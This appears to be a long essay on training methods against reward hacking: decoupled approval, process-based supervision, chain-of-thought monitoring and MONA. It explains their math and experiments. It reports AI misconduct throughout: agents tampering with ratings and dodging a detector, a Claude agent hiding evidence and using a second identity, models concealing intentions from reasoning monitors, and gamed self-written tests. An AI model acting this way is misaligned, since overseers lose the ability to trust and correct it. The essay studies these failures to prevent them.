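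The second problem is competence. An AI that is inventing new technology will consider ideas its overseer has never heard of, and an imagined overseer who knows only what the real one knows can't judge whether they are promising. Byrnes points out that pride doesn't seem to have this problem. A string theorist can take pride in living up to a historical figure, or even a cartoon character, who never understood string theory. I think the most plausible explanation is that the admired figure judges the physicist's honesty or diligence, while the interest in string theory comes from something else. An AI built this way would need a second source of motivation for its technical work, and approval would have to restrain that motivation. Byrnes doesn't present a design that does this.

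### Rating one action while taking another

A proud person imagines a judge's approval, but an agent in training learns from real ratings, which often arrive after it acts. By then, its action may have changed the overseer or the device that records the rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) showed that such an agent can learn to tamper with its ratings even if it looks only one step ahead.

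Suppose the shop's owner enters her ratings in an app. The agent can check the shelves, which she rates 6, or alter the app to add 5 points to her next rating. She rates the alteration 4, but the agent receives a 9, so it learns to alter the app.

The owner could prevent this by rating every proposal before the agent carries it out, but then the agent would have to wait for her each time. Uesato and colleagues' *decoupled approval* avoids the wait. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the owner to rate the other, and training uses only her rating.

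If the agent alters the app on a fifth of its steps, ratings for both actions come out 1 point too high on average, because the agent draws the question separately from the action it takes. Checking the shelves then averages 7 and altering the app averages 5. This 2-point gap is the same as in the owner's true ratings, and it doesn't change however often the agent alters the app.

The general proof is short. Let $k$ be the action in the question, $\delta(s,k)$ the overseer's true rating of it in state $s$, and $c_{s'}$ the amount that the new state $s'$ adds to the recorded rating. A standard training method, the policy gradient, changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the recorded rating times $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The average change is proportional to

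$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

The last term splits into a product because the agent draws $k$ independently of the action that leads to $s'$. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so the pushes towards different actions cancel on average. This leaves only the change that untampered ratings would have produced.

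Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collect apples. The distance between two blocks on the floor stores each rating or reward, so an agent can tamper by pushing a block. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded value ever differed from the true one by more than 10. They trained agents with the policy gradient and with Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action.

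| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

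The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval with the policy gradient matched that rate. However, most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from switching to approval and a one-step horizon, rather than from decoupling. Agents with only those two changes tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but did not go out of their way to look for blocks.

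The penalty illustrates why patching fails. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. After training against it, an agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The overseer in these experiments was a neural network already trained on the true rewards. It gave far better advice than most people could, over roughly 100 million steps. The results therefore show that decoupling can protect good ratings, but they don't establish whether people can provide such ratings. Decoupling may even make rating harder, because the overseer has to judge actions that the agent never takes.

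The proof also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally, which Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An action might raise only its own rating, as when the agent persuades the owner that persuading her was right. If altering the app adds 5 points only to questions about altering the app, the average rating for those questions is 4 plus 5 times the probability that the agent alters it. At a probability of 0.2 the average is 5, below the 6 for checking the shelves. At 0.5 it is 6.5, and training pushes the agent towards tampering. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still work if such actions are rare enough to begin with, but have not proved it.

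### Christiano on high scores in 2026

Christiano returned to the problem of ratings in November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he opened by warning of a high risk that AI systems will take over within three years, and that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the lectures' host, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, called reinforcement learning from human feedback a temporary band-aid. They said this rating method, which Christiano helped invent, gives a model an incentive to score highly without teaching it to genuinely help people.

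Christiano's example was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer blocked it, the agent hid evidence and used a second identity to pose as an ordinary user and make the request look reasonable. The agent was trying to win the maintainer's later approval by a method he would have rejected if anyone had described it to him first.

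Replacing outcomes with approval does not by itself answer the criticism, because an approval rating is also a score. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano said he expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he gave no single current approach more than a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under control.

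## Process-based supervision

Two proposals, both called *process-based supervision*, use approval of single steps as a training method. Stuhlmüller and Byun published the first for Ought in 2022, proposing to break a long task into steps that people understand and to supervise each one. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described the second later that year. He cited Ought and said he got the idea mainly from Christiano. In Karnofsky's version, nobody has to understand how the agent arrives at a step. The agent thinks in isolation, and its overseer judges each step it proposes before anyone carries it out.

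### Steps that people understand

Ought's main example is a person who wants to know whether iron supplements will help or harm them. They might search the scientific literature like this:

1. Clarify the question: which kind of iron, which benefits, and what would settle the decision.
2. Search for papers that might answer it.
3. Check whether each study addresses the question, involved similar people, was a randomized trial or a pooled analysis of such trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias.
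4. Throw out every study that fails a check.
5. Summarize the studies that remain. If there are none, loosen the question and search again.

Ought admits that this is far from a great process, but each step makes sense by itself. A reader can check whether a paper reports a randomized trial without knowing whether iron will help this person. Developers can therefore train a model on that step alone, using examples of people doing it or ratings of the model's attempts. People can also demonstrate and judge how to break up a task, so the system can eventually learn to do that too.

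A system built from separate parts still learns from outcomes if those parts are trained on the final result. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has one network that represents the position, another that predicts how a move will change it, and a third that evaluates it. Training adjusts all three together to win games, so none of them has to do the job it is named for. In Ought's design, each part learns its own job from human examples or ratings. A question-answering system might use one network to write search queries, another to pick out relevant passages and a third to summarize them. If developers instead reward the first network for queries that lead to highly rated final answers, as OpenAI did with its WebGPT system, that network is learning from outcomes.

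Ought gives two arguments for working this way. The first is that it lets developers train AI for tasks whose results nobody can measure in time. For example, developers can't score a forecast of a vaccine's effects over thirty years until those years have passed. Government policy and AI safety research have similar problems. Holding someone's attention or persuading them in a short conversation produces results quickly, so outcome training tends to improve those abilities first. Ought wants AI to also be good at planning and forecasting before the world changes too much.

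People already trust some work because of how it was done. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. But they had evidence about how such parts behave, whereas a thirty-year forecast may depend on steps that nobody has checked against results. The argument for trusting a process therefore seems stronger for a literature review than for such a forecast, because a reader can check many of the review's steps by looking up the answers.

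Ought's second argument is that a system can't game an outcome measure if nobody trains it on one. Ought expects a very capable system to eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that raises its score more easily than doing the job. A system built from parts whose roles people understand might avoid this.

A component could learn to game the ratings of individual steps, just as it could game a measure of outcomes. Ought guards against this by limiting how much computation is hidden and how much unreadable information passes between components. For example, a small component that only decides whether a paper describes a randomized trial has little capacity to learn how to game its ratings.

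### The pull of end-to-end training

Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that developers could almost always improve a system's score on any single measure by training all its parts together for that score. This training gradually changes what the parts do. If the developers of the literature-review system trained every part to raise users' ratings of the final summary, the part that identifies randomized trials might start to accept weaker studies whose conclusions users like. The ratings would go up, but some of the studies labeled as randomized trials would not be randomized trials.

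Computer vision and language processing both began with structured systems, but the fields switched to systems trained end to end because those worked much better. Ought expected strong pressure to make the same switch in most digital systems, but hoped that process-based systems could resist it by reviewing proposed changes to themselves. One part would propose a change and give reasons, and another would reject it if it blurred the role of any component. Ought admitted that this protects only individual systems, and only if there is a fairly clear line between parts with a distinct role and parts without one.

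A commenter on the post doubted that anyone would build such a rule into a system, since its maintainers would be under strong pressure to optimize the final result. The commenter thought cost was a more likely reason to keep parts separate. For example, a robotic arm can use general-purpose vision and movement networks, and many buyers can share the cost of training them. Another reader replied that maintainers also have a reason to care about the process, because a system tuned only to a final score may fail in unfamiliar conditions.

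Developments since 2022 mostly support the doubters. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, now do much of the work that Ought had in mind. People can read this reasoning, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes training in which reinforcement learning rewards the final answer and shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. Ought would have been fairly comfortable with small amounts of outcome optimization in systems otherwise built on process, but training a model's whole chain of reasoning on its final answers goes well beyond that.

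### Thinking in isolation, then proposing a step

Karnofsky's proposal is easy to mistake for Ought's. Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* that he understood Karnofsky's proposal only after exchanging 7,000 words of comments with him. Byrnes had wrongly assumed that it must somehow limit the agent's hidden thinking.

As Byrnes reconstructs it, the proposal addresses one way training can go wrong. An agent does something slightly improper in the real world, such as acquiring money or influence it shouldn't have. Nobody notices, the agent does better at its task, and training reinforces what it did. Over many repetitions, the agent becomes bolder and better at hiding its behavior. The proposal does not address an agent that behaves perfectly throughout training and then suddenly turns on its developers.

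For the shop's agent, the procedure would go like this:

1. The agent thinks about what to do next. It can make notes and consult a stored copy of the web, but it can't send anything out or talk to anyone. This may take hours, and nobody needs to be able to follow it.
2. It proposes a step that it can't take from inside its isolation, such as emailing a supplier. A person could carry this out, or a simple script could do it automatically.
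3. For a small fraction of proposals, the owner stops everything before the step happens and audits it. She judges how reasonable it looks, perhaps against alternatives that the agent produces by repeating its thinking from the same point.
4. Training uses her judgement to adjust only the thinking that the agent has done since the previous step ended. Everything before that counts as fixed.
5. If there is no audit, the step goes ahead. The agent sees what happened and starts thinking again.

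The audits are the only source of training. Most steps go ahead without one, so the agent can still work largely by itself.

Suppose the agent emails a supplier, falsely complaining that a delivery of teapots arrived broken, and the supplier refunds £500. With the extra money, the agent next proposes a better order than it could otherwise have afforded. The owner audits this order. She has the agent repeat its thinking until there are three possible orders, and scores them 9, 8 and 7. Training then strengthens the thinking behind the first order and weakens the thinking behind the third, in proportion to how far each score is from the average of 8.

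Without the £500, the three orders might have scored 6, 5 and 4, averaging 5, and training would have made exactly the same adjustments. The fraud raised all three scores equally, so it didn't affect which thinking the training favoured. Even if the owner had given a single score with no comparison, training would have applied it only to the thinking that came after the refund. If she had trained the agent on the shop's profit over the month, the £500 would have counted in favour of the false complaint.

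The owner audits the complaint before the supplier pays, and only that audit can change how likely the agent is to make another. She will give the complaint a low score if she knows that the teapots arrived intact, but if she doesn't know, she may think it reasonable, and training will then encourage false complaints. The procedure can therefore reinforce misconduct that looks good in advance, but it can't reinforce misconduct for having succeeded. The agent can't learn by experience that larger frauds bring in more money, which removes the main way for small offences to grow into large ones.

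The isolation matters because training rewards the thinking before each proposal. If the agent could send messages while thinking, it might ask a friendly customer to tell the owner how much she would like the next order. If this raised the proposal's score, training would reinforce sending the message along with the thinking. Byrnes considers whether an agent might accidentally break out of its isolation slightly and be rewarded when internet access improved its proposals. He finds this far-fetched, or at least easy to prevent with ordinary security work. The misconfigured connection in Anthropic's 2026 tests suggests that ordinary security work can fail, although those models were not being trained under a scheme like this.

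Byrnes concludes that the procedure solves the problem it was designed for, but he doubts that it is worth using. He thinks such audits would prevent an agent from doing much that is important, and that the agent could still develop dangerous goals.

Ought's design depends on limiting hidden computation and giving each part a role that people understand, so it rules out an agent that thinks unreadably for five hours and then proposes an email. Karnofsky's version allows such an agent, because its safety claim rests on isolating the agent while it thinks and on training that never reaches back past the previous step. This is myopic training, and in January 2025 Byrnes added a note to his post that people now also call the idea MONA.

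### Users whose tastes change

Demski described the danger of an agent changing its owner to make her easier to satisfy. The same danger extends to ordinary users. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, consider an assistant that serves the same users many times and learns to maximize their total satisfaction. It might lead them towards preferences that are easier to predict or satisfy. The users would then truthfully report higher satisfaction.

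Suppose the shop's agent recommends a tea every day to a regular customer, who rates each recommendation out of 10. His tastes are varied and hard to predict, so even good recommendations average 6. If the agent recommends the same sweet tea every day, he rates it 5 each day for the first 30 days. By then he has grown so used to it that he rates it 9 each day for the next 30. Over the 60 days, varied recommendations earn 60 × 6 = 360 points, while the sweet tea earns 30 × 5 + 30 × 9 = 420.

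Suppose recommendations that narrow a user's tastes get 5s at first but lead to 9s later, while a varied recommendation gets a 6 on the first day. An agent that maximizes total satisfaction will narrow the user's tastes. An agent that learns about each recommendation only from its own rating will keep the recommendations varied, because the later 9s don't count towards the earlier recommendations that led to them.

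This removes the incentive to change people, but doesn't prevent the change. If the customer had rated the sweet tea 7 from the start, both agents would have recommended it and his tastes would have narrowed anyway. The second agent would also keep serving his new tastes, with no reason to check whether he would have wanted them.

Uesato and colleagues doubt that patching would work here, because it is hard to see how anyone would measure whether an assistant has changed its users' preferences, especially if the change comes from thousands of recommendations that each look harmless. The earlier decoupled-approval experiments had a true rating to compare with the recorded one, but when a user's preferences change, the new rating is also sincere.

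As with the kettle order, rating single actions is not enough without a short horizon, because an agent trained on the sum of the customer's ratings would still prefer 420 to 360. In their experiments with a model that scored reasoning steps, Uesato and colleagues avoided this by treating each step as a separate episode.

Those experiments could not test the claim about preferences, which the paper presents as a motivation that still lacked empirical support. They used school mathematics problems, which involve no user to influence, and supervising steps led to a similar rate of correct answers as supervising final answers. Uesato and colleagues also warn that mathematics is unusually favourable to outcome rewards. Wrong steps rarely lead to the right number, while manipulating someone may be an effective way to get a high rating from them.

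### The unseen process behind each step

Byrnes's first reaction to process-based supervision was that the name was almost a shell game, because each step the agent prints is itself the outcome of thinking the overseer can't see. An overseer who reads every step might conclude that she knows what the agent is doing, when she has seen only what it chose to print. The agent could have spent the hidden time working out how to escape. Byrnes regards the training procedure as a plan, but he thinks the belief that nothing important happens between the printed steps is only a hope.

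Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought concede part of this, writing that neural networks are always outcome-based to some extent because training sets their internal layers to whatever makes the whole network work well. They propose making the hidden part small. Byrnes is open to the idea that a language model can do only a limited amount of thinking before it produces the next token, and that this might be too little to plan anything dangerous.

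That limit has been rising quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of how well the model solves competition mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute estimated that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on problems that correspond to 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It warned that the figure may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems during training. Solving a mathematics problem is also very different from planning a fraud. Even so, a designer can no longer assume that a model did little thinking in a step because it wrote nothing down.

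Karnofsky's weaker claim is compatible with almost all of the objection because it doesn't depend on knowing what the agent was thinking. A printed proposal is an outcome of hidden thinking, and training rewards whatever thinking produces proposals that auditors like. But that thinking happens within the isolated period, and nothing that happened in the world contributed to the proposal's score. The agent may learn to make proposals look better than they are, but Karnofsky argues that this habit is unlikely to lead to an AI that escapes control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees.

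### Reading the reasoning without rewarding it

Reasoning models do much of their thinking in ordinary language, which makes the hidden process partly visible. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that this text may reveal what training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave, because nobody rewards the text directly. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), developers have already caught reward hacking and other misconduct by reading models' reasoning. The Forum, an industry body, recommends such monitoring as one layer of defence and considers it most useful against harms that require complex reasoning.

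Rewarding a model for good reasoning, as well as for approved steps, can teach it to write reasoning that satisfies the grader. When OpenAI penalized models for writing down bad intentions, the models learned to hide their intentions, and most of the misbehaviour continued.

OpenAI's policy is therefore to read its models' reasoning but not to grade it during reinforcement learning. In 2026 the company restated its commitment to "not applying optimization pressure directly" to the chains of thought of its most advanced reasoning models. However, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that it had mistakenly graded the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of readability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it left the policy unchanged.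 In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a reviewer at the safety organisation Redwood Research judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused.

Anthropic has made the same mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Opus 4 had been exposed earlier, apparently because the company had not decided whether it wanted to avoid the practice. By 2026 it was treating such exposure as a safety lapse. According to a news summary on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic estimates that reasoning leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of training episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls should bring this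 below 0.1%. In its risk report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic acknowledged errors in its training and monitoring processes. It judged that they did not pose significant risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

A model's reasoning can become less informative even if it is never graded. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading pressure acted directly on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, yet that reasoning reveals less about misconduct than its predecessor's did, mostly because its chains of thought are shorter and leave out evidence a monitor would need. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still describes keeping the reasoning open to monitoring as a core goal, but also calls for methods that don't depend on reading it.

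This policy fits Karnofsky's version well, because an auditor can reward the proposed email without rewarding or penalizing the hours of reasoning before it. It fits Ought's version less well, since Ought wants people to supervise the reasoning itself. The conflict is smallest when separate components carry out the steps. If one component decides whether a paper reports a randomized trial and the next receives only that answer, a wrong answer changes the review even if it is well written. Uesato and colleagues make a similar exception for strictly modular systems when they warn that written reasoning need not match a model's internal reasoning. A single model that writes all five steps can do most of its reasoning internally and still print the steps its supervisor expects.

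## Myopic training on far-sighted approval

Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision had no formal statement or experiments behind it until 2025, when the Google DeepMind team published MONA and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Byrnes asked whether MONA was the idea he had described, and one of the paper's authors confirmed that it was.

MONA training adjusts each step only for the reward that step receives, and that reward includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later.

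### Where the foresight comes from

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two sources of foresight in an agent's behavior. In ordinary reinforcement learning, most of the foresight comes from optimization, because training credits each action with the rewards that follow it. Foresight can also come from the reward itself, if whoever sets it gives higher rewards to actions that look useful for later. MONA relies entirely on this second source, which goes against the maxim.

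The two objectives differ in what follows the first term:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{ordinary:}\quad \pi(s_i) &= \arg\max_a \Big( r(s_i,a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Big] \Big)\\[4pt]
\text{MONA:}\quad \pi(s_i) &= \arg\max_a \Big( r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a) \Big)
\end{aligned}$$

Both describe the action that a fully trained policy $\pi$ takes in state $s_i$. In the ordinary objective, the sum adds up the later rewards that the agent actually collects, up to the end of the task at time $T$. MONA drops this sum, keeps the immediate reward $r^I$, and adds the approval $r^A$, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects.

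Suppose the shop's agent can either advertise or begin the kettle scheme by altering the accounting program. The owner sees no point in the alteration and rates it slightly below zero. All figures are in pounds and undiscounted.

| First step | Profit today | Owner's approval | Profit recorded later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertise | −100 | 170 | 180 |
| Alter the accounts | 0 | −20 | 600 |

An agent trained on total recorded profit alters the accounts, because that earns 600 and advertising earns only 80. It still does so if the owner's approval is added to each step's reward but training continues to count all later rewards, because altering the accounts then earns 580 and advertising earns 250. MONA counts only the first two columns, so advertising earns 70 and altering the accounts loses 20.

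The owner could also fix ordinary training by rating the alteration below −350, but she would do that only if she suspected what it was for. Under MONA, any rating below 70 is enough. But MONA also makes the agent rely on her foresight. If she had expected the advertisement to bring in only £70, advertising would have scored −30, and the agent would have altered the accounts instead.

The approval can come from a person, a learned model of people's ratings, a hand-written rule, or another AI system that follows written principles. It can also be slow and expensive. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could commission a research project on whether a step was wise, because training can use the answer long after the agent has taken the step. The agent may even argue for its proposal before the overseer rates it, although this gives it more opportunity to mislead her within a single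 step. The main restriction is that the approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts.

In principle, an agent trained this way can perform as well as any other. If the approval always equals the best return still available after the step, the agent follows the best policy by choosing the highest sum of reward and approval at each step. The owner's shaping rewards worked the same way when she had calculated the best return from every state. A real overseer's estimates will be worse, and the safety argument depends on her failing to foresee some payoffs. She can't give a step credit for a payoff she doesn't foresee, so training gives the agent no incentive to take steps whose only merit is such a payoff.

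### What the agent has reason to influence

Farquhar and colleagues make this argument precise with a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for each action, state and reward, and an arrow from each node to whatever it directly affects. When the agent chooses an action, some of the rewards count towards its objective. The agent has a *control incentive* on a node if it could do better on this objective by setting that node directly.

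Tom Everitt and colleagues proved earlier that the agent has a control incentive on a node exactly when a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that node, to a reward that counts.

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper compares the incentives of the two kinds of agent when they choose action $a_i$. In the diagram, $s_i$ is the state that this action directly affects.

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state $s_i, \dots, s_T$ and every reward $r_i, \dots, r_T$.
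- For a MONA agent, the incentives stop at the present step: they cover the state $s_i$, the immediate reward $r^I_i$ and the approval $r^A_i$.

For the ordinary agent, all the later rewards count. Any later reward $r_j$ lies at the end of the chain

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

which passes through every state along the way, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. For the MONA agent, only two chains end at a reward that counts. Both run from the action to $s_i$, and from there one leads to the immediate reward and the other to the approval. The action still affects $s_{i+1}$ and everything after it, but arrows from those later states lead only to other later states and to rewards that don't count for this action.

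In the shop, altering the accounts changes tomorrow's books, which change tomorrow's rating of the kettle order. An ordinary agent wants the reward that depends on that rating, but a MONA agent gives tomorrow's reward no weight when choosing today's action.

The theorem doesn't remove a MONA agent's incentive to influence today's approval, for example by making the overseer think that a useless step will pay off. The proof also assumes that later states don't affect today's approval, so it holds only if the overseer rates the step without looking at its results.

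The theorem also covers only what training rewards, not what the trained agent does. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent might pursue a scheme that its training never encouraged, perhaps because of a character it acquired elsewhere. It might also reason about its situation while working and pick a step that commits its future selves to a goal of its own. Training on single steps gives it no incentive to do this, but may not remove the tendency either.

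### Writing its own tests

The researchers compared ordinary training with MONA in three artificial environments that each made a particular kind of multi-step hack possible and easy to see. In each of the two language-model tasks, both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether training passed the later reward back to the earlier step.

The first task was programming. In many real projects, nobody can fully specify the result in advance, so a developer may ask an AI system to help write the specification. In this task, the agent read a short description of a Python problem and wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program, which received a score from 0 to 1 based on the share of those tests it passed, with a small deduction for longer programs.

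The researchers had a second language model rate whether each test was valid and correct, but did not instruct it to consider how well the tests covered the problem. This rating had a tenth of the weight of the program's score. They also kept a separate set of thorough tests, which they used only to measure how good the programs really were.

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model released in 2024. It was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

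With ordinary training, the agent scored higher on its own tests but wrote worse programs. After about 500 training steps, it typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to write a program that sorts a list, all ten tests used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order. The agent's program returned its input unchanged and passed every test. Later in training, the agent settled on programs that always returned the same value. The MONA agent scored lower on its own tests but higher on the hidden ones, and its program for the sorting problem did sort the list.

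Suppose the rater gives 1.0 to a varied set of tests and 0.9 to ten copies of one easy test, and these ratings are given a weight of a tenth. If the agent can pass all of the easy tests but only 80% of the varied ones, the total reward is 0.09 + 1.0 = 1.09 for the easy tests and 0.10 + 0.8 = 0.90 for the varied ones, so ordinary training favours the easy tests. MONA trains the first step on the weighted rating alone, which is 0.09 for the easy tests and 0.10 for the varied ones, so it favours the varied ones.

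Ten copies of a correct test are ten correct tests, so a rater that followed its instructions exactly would give both sets full marks. Filan asked Lindner why MONA would then favour either set. Lindner's main explanation is that the rater probably scored thorough tests slightly higher, even though its instructions didn't ask for thoroughness. He also expects that the model would not have started out writing trivial tests, and that nothing in training would have pushed it towards them. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

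Lindner argues that the imperfect rater is a fair stand-in for a person, who might not understand the trick but would find ten identical tests odd. That seems reasonable for this hack, but the argument would be less reassuring for a scheme whose first step looked slightly better than the honest alternative.

### Lending without regard to nationality

In the second task, the agent summarized the relevant facts in a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The developers wanted the agent to ignore the applicant's nationality, so another language model penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

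The researchers built the data so that ignoring nationality would reduce the agent's reward. They first marked applicants for acceptance if their income exceeded their expenses, then reversed 30% of these labels at random. Finally, they made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore matched the label for 70% of applicants, and nationality matched it for all of them.

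A correct decision earned 1 and an incorrect one −1. An agent that used only cash flow could therefore average at most

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

while one that knew the nationality could average 1.

With ordinary training, the agent scored well above 0.4, although its summaries received almost no penalties. It had learned to use nationality indirectly. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and kept the correct label the same. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply. The MONA agent had scored about 0.4, and the change did not affect its score. Each method gave similar results across five runs.

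The researchers also checked whether the scheme needed both steps. They gave the agent's summaries to a copy of the model that had not been trained on the task. Early in ordinary training, this copy decided almost as well as the agent did, so the agent's second step contributed little. Later, the gap widened, which suggests that training had made the two steps work together. By the paper's definition, the early scheme was closer to a single-step hack and the later one was a multi-step hack.

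MONA's success here may be partly due to weak training. The second step earns an immediate reward for correct decisions, so MONA still encourages the agent to exploit any trace of nationality that its summary contains. When Filan asked why this hadn't happened, Lindner guessed that the training wasn't strong enough or the model wasn't good enough at picking up such traces. He thought it might still happen with more optimization, particularly because the agent only needs to learn whether the applicant is Welsh or English.

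The task was also easy for a short-sighted agent because the applications were short and the summaries could be any length. Nothing rewarded the first step for including useful facts, but the agent could repeat nearly everything. Lindner said the team was surprised that this was enough. If the applications were long and the summaries had to be short, the overseer would probably have to reward relevance too.

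### A reward with the wrong sign

In one run described in the updated paper, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitoring reward, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it, and still used it indirectly. This casts doubt on a natural explanation for the agent's behaviour, that the penalty taught it not to mention nationality.

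Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention an applicant's nationality. Because it rarely did, training had little chance to reinforce the behavior, even though a frank summary would have earned more reward. If they are right, a model's written work may not reveal its reasons even when developers have avoided penalizing frankness. OpenAI's policy of not grading its models' reasoning protects against one cause of concealment, but a habit from earlier training might be another.

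The accident also shows that the first step's reward contributed little in this task. Reversing that reward barely affected the ordinary agent, so the gap between the two methods came almost entirely from the horizon. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence for myopic optimization but provides very little evidence about far-sighted approval.

### A camera and two boxes

The third environment did test approval. An agent can push two boxes around a four-by-four grid with a hole in one corner. The developers want it to push one box into the hole. A camera watches the hole, and the task ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for every box it pushes in and loses 0.01 for every move, with a limit of 50 moves. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, the task doesn't end when the other goes in, so the agent can push in both.

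Suppose pushing in one box takes 5 moves, and blocking the camera and then pushing in both takes 15. The honest return is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, while the hack returns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will block the camera.

To produce the approval, the researchers calculated a well-behaved policy that always pushes in exactly one box. The approval for a move was the return this policy would get if it took over afterwards. A sensible move that leaves the policy 4 moves from finishing gets an approval of 0.96, while a move towards blocking the camera that leaves it 6 moves away gets 0.94. The policy would never exploit a blocked camera, so moving to block it only wastes time and slightly lowers the approval.

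The agent learned the intended behaviour when approval was accurate and the horizon was one move. As the researchers lengthened the horizon, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the hack took few moves and eventually from nearly all starting positions.

The researchers then added random errors to the approval. In the example above, a bad move lowers the approval by only 0.02, so large errors hide the difference, and an agent that looks one move ahead wanders about without finishing. An agent that looks further ahead does better because it can take account of the real reward for pushing in a box. If it looks too far ahead, it also takes account of the reward for the second box, which leads it to hack. Even with large errors, the agent did well without hacking at a range of intermediate horizons, and Lindner gave 5 to 15 moves as an example. Larger errors raise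 the shortest horizon that works but have little effect on the horizon at which hacking begins, because that depends on how long the hack takes to produce its reward.

Lindner told Filan that approval errors did much less damage than he had expected. But random errors are a mild test, because they are unlikely to favour every step of a scheme. An overseer who consistently overrated one kind of move could do more harm. When the researchers removed the approval entirely, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very inaccurate approval.

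Another experiment tested whether MONA can remove a hack the agent has already learned or only keeps the agent from trying one. The researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained this behaviour away and taught the agent to push in one box, in about as many training steps as it needed when starting from scratch. Three runs gave similar results. This is the most direct evidence that MONA changes what training rewards as well as what the agent tries, although it comes from a very small world in which the approval was accurate.

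The paper also reports a failed experiment. Two language-model agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of cooperating, including telling each other their limits, but always went back to competitive bidding, so MONA had no collusion to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the complicated training setup. Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack, even when one would earn more reward.

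### How much to put into one step

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. For example, after writing reasonable tests, the programming agent sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test input and returned the expected answer instead of solving the general problem. Neither method removes the incentive to do this, but the researchers removed it by penalizing long programs.

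Designers who use MONA therefore have to decide how much the agent may do before the overseer rates it. Short steps give the agent fewer ways to mislead the overseer, and Farquhar and colleagues add that they also limit how much harm a successful deception can do. But very short steps make the overseer's work harder, because she has to see how a tiny action contributes to a distant result.

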